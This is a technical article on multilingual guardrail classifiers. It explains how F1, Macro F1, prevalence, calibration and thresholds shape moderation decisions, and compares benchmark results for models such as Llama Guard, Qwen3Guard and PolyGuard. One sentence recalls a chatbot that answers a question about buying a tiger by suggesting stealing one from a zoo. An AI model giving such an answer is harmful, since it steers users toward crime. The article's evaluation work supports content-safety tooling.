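# Multilingual guardrail models in deployment: what live moderation requires beyond benchmark scores

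## Guardrail models and how they are scored

A guardrail model is a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe under a policy, the written rules that define unsafe content for a given service. It runs separately from the chatbot or social platform it protects, so an operator can update or replace it without changing the rest of the system. Multilingual guardrail models cover anywhere from a handful of languages to more than a hundred. Developers usually compare them by F1, a single score computed on a prepared test set. Companies choosing a model have to use these scores to predict how it will handle live messages, many of which mix languages, use altered spellings or depend on what a particular community considers a joke.

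### One message, from score to appeal

Suppose a player types this in an online game's chat: "Bro, agar server phir se down hua to main developer ko maar dunga." The sentence is Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, and means "Bro, if the server goes down again I'll kill the developer." The game's policy forbids threats of violence, but most players would read the line as grumbling.

The guardrail model first produces a score between 0 and 1, which is higher the more likely a violation appears. Most recent guardrail models are language models, which assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the score comes from those probabilities. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained Meta's first such model to begin its output with either "safe" or "unsafe", so that the probability of the first token serves as the score. *Shieldstral* (2026)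 presents a model whose input is a text plus a yes/no question about it, for example whether the text promotes violence. If z_yes and z_no are the raw values the model gives to the two answers, the score is

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

To turn the score into a label, the model flags every text that scores above a threshold. Shieldstral's default threshold is 0.5, but a service can set its own. If the Hinglish line scores 0.62, the model flags it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

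*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes its model's output as a signal on which the surrounding application acts, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) lists the usual actions as allowing, blocking, logging, routing and escalating. A game studio might allow every message scored under 0.4, block every message over 0.9 and send the rest to human review. Human review is a person's decision on a text that a guardrail model has flagged or that a user has reported or appealed. At 0.62, the message goes to a moderator. A moderator who speaks Hindi will probably recognise the exaggeration and release it, but one who relies on a literal translation will see a death threat.

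If the line had scored 0.93, the system would have blocked it at once, and the player could have appealed. But appeals correct only wrongful blocks. When the filter lets a real threat through, the studio learns of it only if another player reports it.

### Chatbots and platforms

A guardrail model for a chatbot checks the user's prompt before the chatbot answers, the response before the user reads it, or both. Lenin and colleagues write that most production deployments of language models now have guards on both sides, although they give no count. On a forum, social network or game, the guardrail model checks what people write to one another. For example, Discourse, which makes forum software, offers a plugin that scores posts for toxicity with an outside service and flags those above a threshold for moderators.

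Tools built for one setting do not work as well in the other. In the Llama Guard paper, Inan and colleagues gave four reasons why the moderation services of 2023 made poor chatbot filters: they did not distinguish the user's side of a conversation from the AI's, they enforced a fixed policy, customers could reach them only over the internet and so could not retrain them, and the models behind them were small. The last three were limitations of the products of the time, and later releases have addressed them. The first is more fundamental, because a harmless question can get a harmful answer, so the two need separate verdicts. In an example from the paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the AI suggests stealing one from a zoo.

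Posts on a platform differ from chatbot prompts and replies. They are public or sent to other people, and the harm often lies in how they affect those readers. The Hinglish line might frighten the developer if sent to them directly, but it frightens nobody when typed to a chatbot. A request for bomb-making instructions worries a chatbot's operator because the chatbot may comply, whereas the same request on a forum provides no instructions unless someone answers it. The consequences of error differ too. A user whose prompt is wrongly blocked usually has to rephrase it, but wrongly removing a post takes away something a person said in front of others and may count against their account.

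Findings about language carry over fairly well from prompts to posts. A guardrail model that cannot understand prompts in Hindi written in Latin letters is unlikely to understand such posts. Error rates carry over much less well because they depend on which texts the model receives, what the policy forbids and how often people break it.

### From fixed categories to written policies

Before language models took over this work, the best-known tool was Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study the tool and calls it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. It also finds that research results shifted when Jigsaw changed the underlying model without notice. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers customers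 no direct help in moving to a replacement.

Llama Guard, released in December 2023, set the pattern for later guardrail models. Inan and colleagues further trained a general language model with seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses, labelled under six categories of harm, and kept the rest for evaluation. Its successor, Llama Guard 3, covers eight languages and follows a standard list of hazards from the industry group MLCommons, according to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model page.

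The multilingual models of 2025 covered more languages, mostly through translation. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) assembled 1.91 million training samples in 17 languages, of which 1.47 million are machine translations from English and most of the rest are real conversations with chatbots. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to adapt culturally specific English examples to the target culture before translating them, changing details such as names, festivals and food. Its dataset has 386,661 samples in nine languages. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has the widest coverage, with 119 languages and dialects according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), but Chinese and English make up almost half of its training data. All the languages outside the top thirteen, including Hindi, share 5.64% of it.

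All three teams built fixed-taxonomy models, whose harm categories are set during training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people train a traditional classifier by labeling thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier infers a boundary from the labels. It does not take the policy text as input. If the game studio decides to tolerate exaggerated threats about server trouble, it has to collect new examples and retrain the model, or raise the threshold and let through more content of every kind.

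A policy-conditioned guardrail takes the policy as input along with the text, so its operator can change the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model of this type, in October 2025. According to OpenAI, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it, and it is slow and expensive to run on everything. For some risks, OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant texts and sends only those to a slower model. A written policy does not remove the language problem either. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with the safety-tools nonprofit ROOST, recommends manual review for ambiguous cases and calls it especially helpful for regional or language differences.

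The two types overlap. OpenAI's guide lists Llama Guard among "prebaked" models, which have built-in definitions of harm. But Inan and colleagues included the category list in the model's input and trained the model to disregard any category missing from that list, so a user could already drop or swap categories in 2023. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes the Llama Guard family as working from a fixed set of general risks. A deployer can test a model directly by changing a rule, running the same texts again, and checking whether the right verdicts change.

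Much of the work in 2026 aimed to make policy-conditioned models efficient enough for live use. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* announced an openly downloadable model with three billion parameters. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, describe a four-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA that handles images as well as text in 12 languages. It can write out its reasoning on request, though this did not consistently improve its F1. PolicyLM-1.7B, released in October, is one of a group of "decision models" that return scores for preset answers instead of writing text. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, explain that operators of live chat have mostly stayed with fixed classifiers because a model that writes out its answer needs seconds for each message. They present PolicyLM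 as fast enough for live chat.

Services now use both older and newer guardrail models. *UniGuard* (2026) describes Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard-Gen, both fixed-taxonomy models, as widely used. OpenAI uses an internal relative of gpt-oss-safeguard in ChatGPT Agent and its video generator Sora 2, and in some launches safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power. According to Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, Mistral built Shieldstral partly to check inputs and outputs in its own product Vibe. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) claims that some of the world's largest websites use the company's CoPE models in production, but doesn't name them. Most of this information comes from the models' makers, and it doesn't show which models screen most Hindi or Arabic messages.

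### The counts behind the scores

Every common score starts from a confusion matrix, a table that sets the model's labels against the correct ones. Here is an invented one for a test set of 1,000 messages, half of them unsafe:

| Correct label | Model flags the text | Model passes the text |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (500) | 430 true positives (TP) | 70 false negatives (FN) |
| Safe (500) | 50 false positives (FP) | 450 true negatives (TN) |

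Five measures follow from these counts:

- Precision, the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe: TP / (TP + FP) = 430 / 480 ≈ 0.90.
- Recall, the share of unsafe texts that the model flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 430 / 500 = 0.86.
- False positive rate, the share of safe texts wrongly flagged: FP / (FP + TN) = 50 / 500 = 0.10.
- False negative rate, the share of unsafe texts missed: FN / (TP + FN) = 70 / 500 = 0.14, which is 1 minus recall.
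- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 860 / 980 ≈ 0.88.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model needs both to be high to earn a high F1. But a model that flagged every message in this set would still have an F1 of 0.67, from perfect recall and a precision of 0.50, even though no service could use it. The formula does not include true negatives. F1 also depends on prevalence, the share of texts in a stream that are unsafe, and falls as unsafe texts become rarer even when the false positive and false negative rates stay the same.

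F1 also depends on the threshold. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a third label, "controversial", which the user can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Switching the largest version from strict to loose mode raises its F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on ToxicChat but lowers it from 91.4 to 76.0 on Aegis, both English test sets. The headline average in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses the better mode for each test set. A live service can't choose modes this way because it has no correct labels for incoming messages.

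Macro F1 is an unweighted average of several F1 scores:

Macro F1 = (F1₁ + F1₂ + … + F1ₖ) / k

Macro F1 can average over classes, languages or whole benchmarks. In the table above, treating "safe" as the target gives an F1 of 900 / 1,020 ≈ 0.88, so the Macro F1 over the two classes is also about 0.88. Lenin and colleagues average over six English test sets, while Kumar and colleagues report plain F1 for the unsafe class. Similar scores in two papers can therefore measure quite different things. Averaging over languages also hides the weak ones. A model with an F1 of 0.90 in English, 0.88 in Spanish and 0.62 in Hindi has a Macro F1 of 0.80, and Singh and colleagues warn that aggregate scores can mask such failures.

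### Prepared test sets and live messages

Nearly all published scores come from curated splits, which are test sets whose items researchers selected, wrote, translated or balanced rather than drew at random from live traffic. The PolyGuard test set, for example, consists of about 29,000 samples translated from an English dataset. For BabelSafe, Zhao and colleagues had five language models label each item and kept only the items on which at least four agreed. This makes the labels more dependable but removes many of the cases on which reasonable judges would disagree, which are common in a moderator's queue.

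Live text differs in other ways too. It can be code-mixed, combining two or more languages within one message or sentence, or romanised, with a language such as Hindi or Arabic typed in Latin letters. The gamer's complaint is both. Live text is also subject to drift, a change over time in the texts a system sees or in which texts count as unsafe, as when players coin a new insult or the studio rewrites its rules.

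A good average score can hide a basic fault. Lenin and colleagues found that the first version of their response filter relied largely on the user's prompt rather than the chatbot's answer. It had a Macro F1 of 72.8 over six benchmarks, but when they gave it pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, it classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Ordinary test sets had not exposed the fault because their harmful answers are usually harmful from the first word and can be predicted from the prompt alone.

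A high score on a curated split shows only that a model, at one threshold, mostly agreed with one set of labels on one set of texts. The game studio needs to know how many of its flags will be mistakes, how many threats in romanised Hindi the filter will miss, whether players can learn to evade it, and whether any of these answers will still hold next year. Which of these can the studio infer from the score?

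## What Macro F1 can and cannot tell a deployer

### The same filter at different prevalence

Because F1 depends on the prevalence of unsafe messages, a model that scores well on a test set can score poorly in live use. Suppose a guardrail model has a recall of 0.92 and a false positive rate of 0.04. On a test set of 1,000 messages, half of them unsafe, it catches 460 of the 500 unsafe messages and wrongly flags 20 of the 500 safe ones. Its F1 for the unsafe class is about 0.94.

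Now the game studio runs this model on a million chat messages, of which 1% are unsafe. The model catches 9,200 of the 10,000 unsafe messages, but it also wrongly flags 4% of the 990,000 safe ones, or 39,600 messages. Only about 19% of all flags are correct, and F1 falls to about 0.31. Safe messages now outnumber unsafe ones by 99 to 1, so even a low error rate on them produces more wrong flags than correct ones.

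With r for recall, f for the false positive rate and π for prevalence, the general formula is

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f × (1 − π) / π)

*Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models, gives an equivalent expression and uses it to restate F1 at a chosen prevalence. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposed the same kind of correction for precision-based metrics in general. A deployer who knows r and f can therefore work out F1 for its own traffic. A published F1 alone is not enough, because many pairs of r and f give the same score. For the model above, the formula gives:

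| Unsafe share of messages | Precision | F1, unsafe class | F1, safe class | Macro F1 over both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

Macro F1 over the two classes hides much of the decline, because almost any filter scores well on the safe class when nearly all content is safe. If only 1% of content were unsafe, a filter that flagged nothing would still get a Macro F1 of 0.50.

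A prevalence of 1% is a plausible assumption, since Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *HATEDAY* that hate speech made up 0.7% of tweets on average. Prepared test sets contain far more unsafe text, and the share varies from one set to another. In the six English benchmarks that Lenin and colleagues used for HaloGuard 2.0, a filter for chatbot responses, it ranges from 16.7% to 57.4%. The model in the example would have an F1 of 0.87 at 16.7% and 0.94 at 57.4%, a wider gap than the one between many competing models.

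The example's error rates are realistic for a benchmark. On a test set where 16.6% of responses are unsafe, the multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 has an average recall of 92.5%, a false positive rate of 6.1% and a precision of 75.5%. If 1% of responses were unsafe, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 13%.

These error rates may not hold in live use. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, ran a similar calculation on constructed data and warned that the two groups of texts rarely stay the same when prevalence changes. Test designers often include safe texts that look dangerous, whereas much of a game's chat is "gg" and "nice shot", so the live false positive rate could be well below 4%. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, precision in the example would be 65%. Live violations may also be harder to catch than the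 test items. The calculation takes the error rates as given, so the studio still has to measure them on its own messages.

### Three averages with one name

Macro F1 can be an average over classes, languages or benchmarks, and the three are easy to confuse. One table in the HaloGuard 2.0 report has a Macro F1 row that lists 83.6 for the English model and 83.1 for the multilingual one. The first score is an average over six English benchmarks and the second is an average over 17 languages on a single benchmark, so the half-point difference doesn't show which model is better.

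*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) found that researchers compute macro F1 in two ways. Some average the F1 scores of the classes, while others average precision and recall over the classes first and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. The results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. For the million messages above, the first method gives 0.65 and the second gives 0.73. Another drawback of the second method, noted in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024), is that its result can't be split into a score for each class.

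An average over languages can rise while one language gets worse. Suppose the studio is considering an update to its filter:

| Language | Share of messages | F1, old version | F1, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Spanish | 10% | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Hindi | 70% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Macro F1 | | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The update makes the filter worse for the language that most players use, even though it looks like a small improvement. Weighting each language's F1 score by its traffic gives 0.70 for the old version and 0.67 for the new one. These figures are only a rough guide, because a weighted average of F1 scores usually differs from the F1 of the combined traffic. The studio would have to pool the errors from all languages to calculate the combined F1.

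Averaging over benchmarks raises the same weighting problem. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared ResponseGuard, a filter for chatbots that handle images and text, with filters that write out their reasoning first. The paper weighted each test set by its size, following the earlier work that supplied the benchmark. On response moderation, ResponseGuard scored 77.31 and the more efficient of the two reasoning filters scored 77.14. A plain average of the same six scores reverses the order, with about 79.7 for ResponseGuard and 80.0 for the reasoning filter. Both weightings are valid, but neither is based on the mix of messages at a particular service.

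### Turning costs into a threshold

F1 treats a false positive and a false negative as equally bad: swapping one for the other leaves the denominator of 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) unchanged. Few services would agree with that. If a guardrail model's score p is the true probability that a text is unsafe, there is a simple rule for acting on it. Let C_FP be the cost of wrongly flagging a safe text and C_FN the cost of missing an unsafe one. Flagging the text has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and passing it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

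p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed threat is 20 times as bad for the studio as an unnecessary review, it should send every message scoring above 1/21, or about 0.05, to a moderator. Its earlier cut-off of 0.4 makes sense only if a missed threat is 1.5 times as bad. Wrongly blocking a message without review does more damage than an unnecessary review, so C_FP is larger and the threshold for blocking should be higher.

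The threshold with the best F1 can have a high cost. Baygin and colleagues compared five ways of setting a threshold on constructed data with 10% prevalence, again weighting a miss 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. The threshold chosen to maximise F1 had the highest F1, 0.74, but also the highest cost, 473.5 units per 1,000 cases. A threshold chosen to minimise cost reduced it to 279.5 units, with an F1 of 0.59.

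That lower-cost threshold was 0.353, far from the 0.05 that the rule gives for the same costs. The scores in this experiment were not true probabilities. Only about 9% of the cases that scored between 0.353 and 0.415 were positive, according to the published rates. A team that applied the cost rule to scores like these would flag far too many cases.

### Are the scores probabilities?

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of unsafe texts, so that about 80% of texts scored near 0.8 are unsafe. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of texts.

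Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, for nine chatbot filters on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average error was 14.4% on prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% on responses (MD-Judge). Several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. The error also varied widely between datasets. For the first Llama Guard, it was 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another. On prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards, WildGuard had a calibration error of 34.9% despite an F1 of 92.8.

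Liu and colleagues also tried to correct the scores without retraining the models. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw values by a constant, which makes overconfident scores less extreme but keeps their order. It reduced Llama Guard's average error on prompts only slightly, from 28.5% to 26.3%. Contextual calibration estimates a model's bias by giving it an empty text. It helped most models on prompts but raised WildGuard's error from 14.4% to 24.1%.

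Newer models are better calibrated, at least on benchmarks. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that extra training for robustness cut the calibration error of Llama Guard models by 35–40% on one test set, while the Granite Guardian models were fairly well calibrated from the start. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot filter that compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain a text. Its average calibration error was 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. ResponseGuard's was 4.3%, which Na reduced to 1.5% with temperature scaling. When ResponseGuard left undecided the half of the cases it was least sure about, its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. This helps if a second, stronger filter can handle the undecided cases, but the studio could not hand half a million messages to moderators.

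Low calibration error on a benchmark doesn't make a model's scores accurate probabilities in live traffic, because the probability that a text is unsafe also depends on how common unsafe texts are. Lek and colleagues convert their model's output into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If a score of 0.90 is exactly right on a test set where half the texts are unsafe, a text with that score has 9:1 odds of being unsafe. If only 1% of live messages are unsafe, the prior odds fall from 1:1 to 1:99, so the odds for this text become 9:99, a probability of about 8%. The studio's rule of blocking everything over 0.9 would then block some messages with only a one in twelve chance of being threats.

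### One threshold or one per language

A single threshold may not suit every language, because scores are unlikely to be calibrated on each language's own traffic and errors are unlikely to do equal harm in each. For example, if a model saw the Hindi word "maar" (hit or kill) mostly in real threats during training, a score of 0.6 might mean a 60% chance of a violation in English but 15% in romanised Hindi. The prevalence of violations may also differ between languages, and a wrong flag does more harm in a language for which the studio has no moderator who can correct it. The calibration studies above compare models and datasets rather than languages, so they don't measure these differences.

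Lenin and colleagues used one decision rule for all their benchmarks, reasoning that the distribution a request comes from is unknown in deployment. They found that choosing a threshold for each benchmark would have inflated their Macro F1 by about three points. This is a good reason to distrust scores obtained that way, but a weaker argument against setting a threshold for each language, since a service can often detect the language of a message. The studio would still need labelled messages in every language to set those thresholds, and it would have to decide how to handle Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English.

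A threshold can also stop working when the input changes. *UniGuard* describes a test in which researchers tuned a confidence threshold on development data and deferred everything below it to a person or a stronger model. On new kinds of input, a version trained without the team's calibration method still had a high F1 on the cases it decided, but it decided a much smaller share of the inputs. The F1 score did not reflect the extra work this created, most of which went to the reviewers.

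### Small samples for each language

Many test sets contain only a few hundred unsafe items per language. If a model catches 180 of 200, its measured recall is 0.90, with a standard error of √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200), or about 0.021. The 95% margin is twice that, or about 4 percentage points either way. The Wilson interval, which Baygin and colleagues use for proportions like this, runs from 85% to 93%. Halving the margin would require about four times as many unsafe items.

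PolyGuardPrompts, the test set behind the multilingual HaloGuard result, has 1,709 conversations in each language and about 280 unsafe responses. At a recall of 0.90, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so a two-point lead in Hindi could easily be due to chance. Researchers can detect smaller differences by running both models on the same items and looking only at those where they disagree.

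Adding languages reduces the uncertainty in a score by less than the total number of responses suggests. The 29,053 responses in PolyGuardPrompts are mostly the same conversations in 17 languages, and a conversation that is hard to judge in French is probably hard in German too. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this effect with an invented study of 700 measurements from ten people. Treating the measurements as independent gave an interval for accuracy of 0.83 to 0.88, but resampling by person gave 0.68 to 0.92.

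Estimating a false positive rate requires an especially large sample, because small differences in the rate matter a lot at low prevalence. Ten wrong flags among 1,000 safe test items suggest a rate of 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. On the studio's million messages, that range corresponds to 5,400 to 18,100 wrong flags.

### F1 against the alternatives

Researchers keep reporting F1 for good reasons. It requires only a labelled test set and a list of verdicts, so they can compute it even for a commercial service that returns no scores. It also avoids accuracy's worst fault because it leaves out true negatives. When 1% of content is harmful, a filter that flags nothing is 99% accurate. Finally, F1 lets a team compare many models on the same data and drop the clearly inadequate ones.

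Macro F1 is less reliable for picking the best of the remaining models. On the half-unsafe test set, the model from the first example scores 0.94, while a more cautious model with a recall of 0.87 and a false positive rate of 0.005 scores 0.93. On the million live messages, the cautious model misses 500 more violations but makes 34,650 fewer wrong flags, and its F1 is 0.74 against the first model's 0.31. The test-set ranking of two models is certain to hold at every prevalence only if one of them has both the higher recall and the lower false positive rate.

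Average precision summarises precision over all thresholds, so it doesn't depend on an arbitrary threshold such as 0.5. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, Lek and colleagues found that the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the best area under the precision-recall curve of the 13 models they compared, 90.5, but an F1 at 0.5 of only 69.0. Their own model scored 84.5 and 77.6 on the same measures. Qwen3Guard was better at ranking the prompts, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for it, which a deployer could change. Tonneau and colleagues chose average precision for their study of tweets because it suits data in which one class is rare. Like F1, though, it falls as the positive class becomes rarer. In one of Baygin and colleagues' examples, it dropped from 0.88 to 0.35 when the positive share went from 50% to 1%, although the score distributions stayed the same. It also counts thresholds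 that no service would use.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate comes closer to answering the studio's question, and prevalence doesn't affect it as long as the scores of safe and unsafe texts keep the same distributions. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to classify chatbot prompts and responses, and tested it with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, its recall was 76.9% at the default threshold, but it wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe texts. When the researchers limited wrong flags to 1% of safe texts, recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without, even though reasoning generally improved accuracy. They traced the problem to overconfidence. In one case, the model first gave a safe text a 9% chance of being unsafe, then raised its estimate to 99% by the end of its reasoning. Na found the same pattern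 in a reasoning filter that put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold.

The limit on the false positive rate has to fit the service. On the studio's traffic, even a 1% rate means 9,900 wrong flags, compared with only 4,000 correct ones at a recall of 40%.

Reporting the worst language's score reveals failures that an average can hide, such as the 64.2 for Hindi within HaloGuard's average of 83.1. But the lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be too low. If a model had true recall of 0.90 in all 17 languages and researchers tested each on 200 unsafe items, the lowest result would typically be about 0.86. The worst language may also be one that nobody uses on the service.

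A developer would help the studio most by publishing recall and the false positive rate for each language at a stated threshold, with the number of items behind each figure. The studio could then add its own prevalence and costs. Lenin and colleagues publish both rates by language group, so a deployer can at least begin the calculation for their model.

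## Results on curated multilingual benchmarks

Much of the published evidence on how guardrail models perform outside English comes from three test sets: PolyGuardPrompts, the CultureGuard test set and BabelSafe. They contain chatbot prompts and responses rather than posts, and were made mostly by language models. Good models have an F1 between 0.8 and 0.9 on the first two, but some of the same models fall below 0.1 on parts of BabelSafe.

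### How the test sets are made

Kumar and colleagues built the roughly 29,000 items of PolyGuardPrompts from the test split of WildGuardMix, an English collection of prompts and chatbot responses. GPT-4o drafted a translation of each item, listed likely errors in the draft and revised it. The labels carry over from English, so a Hindi prompt counts as unsafe if its English original does. Because every language has the same items, a low score in Thai can't come from harder questions, although translation errors could contribute. However, the Hindi part contains only requests that originated in English.

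Joshi and colleagues started from a different English dataset, made by NVIDIA, and adapted its culturally specific items before translation. In the Indian version, a request for a joke about Jews became a request for a joke about Sardars, a term for Sikh men. Four models then voted on whether each rewritten item was safe, and the researchers dropped any item whose label had changed. They used Google Translate to translate the items into the other languages, then translated each one back into English and dropped it if a guardrail model judged it differently from the original. The main test set has 17,676 items in nine languages.

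These filters remove many bad labels, but they also remove texts whose safety depends on culture. If a remark is harmless in America but a serious insult in India, the vote should change its label, and the filters will then remove it. The remaining items mostly test whether a model recognises the same harms with local names and customs. Training on plain translations is decent preparation for that. PolyGuard-Qwen, the seven-billion-parameter PolyGuard model, has no cultural adaptation in its training data, but it matches the final CultureGuard model's F1 of 95.1 on the culturally adapted prompts. On the adapted responses, though, the CultureGuard model leads by 93.5 to 85.7.

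Zhao and colleagues built BabelSafe without any translation. They used GPT-5 to extract rules from 17 laws, drafts and guidelines on AI in their original languages. Chinese has 157 rules from five documents, and Turkish has ten from a draft bill. Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish all draw on the EU AI Act, so the 13 language settings represent fewer than 13 separate policies. Language models then wrote "seed" prompts that break each rule, along with safe counterparts, and "refined" prompts that hide the same intent in professional or bureaucratic language. The dataset has 51,000 items, of which 20,000 are for testing.

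### One model, five different scores

In 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested 11 existing guardrail models and their own, BabelGuard, on BabelSafe and six older test sets. The table gives F1 scores for six models on prompts. XSafety is an older set of 28,000 items in ten languages.

| Model | PolyGuardPrompts | CultureGuard | XSafety | BabelSafe, seed | BabelSafe, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
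| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| CultureGuard model (8B) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (7B) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| BabelGuard-7B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Qwen3Guard's score drops from 0.85 to 0.27 to 0.08, so no single score describes how well it works in other languages. The models' ranking varies less than their scores. Among the four fixed-taxonomy models at the top of the table, PolyGuard-Qwen is first or joint first in every column and Llama Guard 3 is always last. Qwen3Guard scores higher than the CultureGuard model on PolyGuardPrompts and lower everywhere else. gpt-oss-safeguard changes rank the most, from fourth of the six models on the CultureGuard prompts to second on BabelSafe, where it received the relevant rule with each text.

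Two papers' results on the same benchmark can also measure different things, as they do with XSafety. PolyGuard-Qwen's F1 on XSafety is 0.65 in Joshi and colleagues' results, 0.44 in Zhao and colleagues', and about 0.36 for the non-English part in Kumar and colleagues'. XSafety was designed to test whether chatbots give harmful answers, and Kumar and colleagues point out that some of its prompts are harmless in themselves. They used GPT-4o to decide which prompts were unsafe.

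Joshi and colleagues seem to have counted every non-English prompt in XSafety as unsafe. On the Arabic part, their final model has a recall of 49.75% and an F1 of 66.44, which is exactly the F1 that this recall gives when precision is perfect (2r / (1 + r), where r is recall). The same relation holds for the other models and the other non-English languages, as well as for the non-English parts of MultiJail and the whole of Aya Red-teaming, two small sets of harmful prompts. Either no model wrongly flagged a safe prompt or, far more plausibly, no prompts were labelled safe, in which case a filter that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

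The final CultureGuard model and PolyGuard-Qwen each have the higher F1 on their own developers' prompts. PolyGuard-Qwen leads by 84.7 to 79.3 on PolyGuardPrompts, and the CultureGuard model leads by 85.2 to 84.9 on the CultureGuard set. The CultureGuard model also scores higher on all four outside tests that Joshi and colleagues used, but three of these, XSafety, MultiJail and Aya Red-teaming, carry little or no penalty for wrong flags. Its higher scores on those three show that it catches more harmful prompts, but not that it is the better filter for a service with mostly harmless traffic.

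Rankings change again when the texts are closer to social media posts. In 2025, Kumar and colleagues measured recall on eight collections of toxic or harmful text. On Salad-Data, a set of harmful questions of the kind people ask chatbots, PolyGuard-Qwen caught 97% and Google's text moderation service caught 27%. On toxic Ukrainian texts, Google's service caught 87% and PolyGuard-Qwen 65%. On toxic Thai tweets, Aegis-Defensive, an older NVIDIA model, caught 67%, PolyGuard-Qwen 46%, and Llama Guard 3 12%.

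One likely reason is a difference in policy. A filter built to detect people asking a chatbot for dangerous help isn't designed to flag a plain insult. *HaloGuard 1.0* states this position openly and excludes RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic text, because the HaloGuard model gives an insult without a harmful request a score near zero. The model would therefore be unsuitable for the game studio's chat, even if it had a high F1 on chatbot prompts.

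### Why the BabelSafe scores are so low

Qwen3Guard's 0.08 may be due to the content of BabelSafe's rules rather than a failure to understand languages other than English. The German rules include sections on human oversight, conformity assessment and CE marking, the label that lets a product be sold in the EU. A prompt can count as unsafe because it asks for help bypassing required monitoring or hiding that content is AI-generated. The usual hazard lists, which cover topics such as violence, hate and weapons, have no category for most of this.

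Qwen3Guard flagged only 4% of the unsafe refined prompts and almost none of the safe ones. Many of those verdicts may have been correct under its own policy. The score mostly measures how much the benchmark's policy differs from Qwen3Guard's, and it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a death threat in German. It matters to deployers with unusual rules because it shows that a fixed-taxonomy model can miss nearly all violations of a rule its taxonomy lacks.

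The two policy-conditioned models, gpt-oss-safeguard and BabelGuard-7B, received the rule along with each prompt. BabelGuard had another advantage: its developers trained it on BabelSafe's training split, which has the same rules and templates as the test split. Zhao and colleagues also tested an earlier version of BabelGuard on rules they had kept out of its training data, so it is possible to separate the two advantages:

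| Model and setting | Seed prompts | Refined prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-7B, rules in training, rule supplied | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| BabelGuard-7B, rules in training, no rule supplied | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
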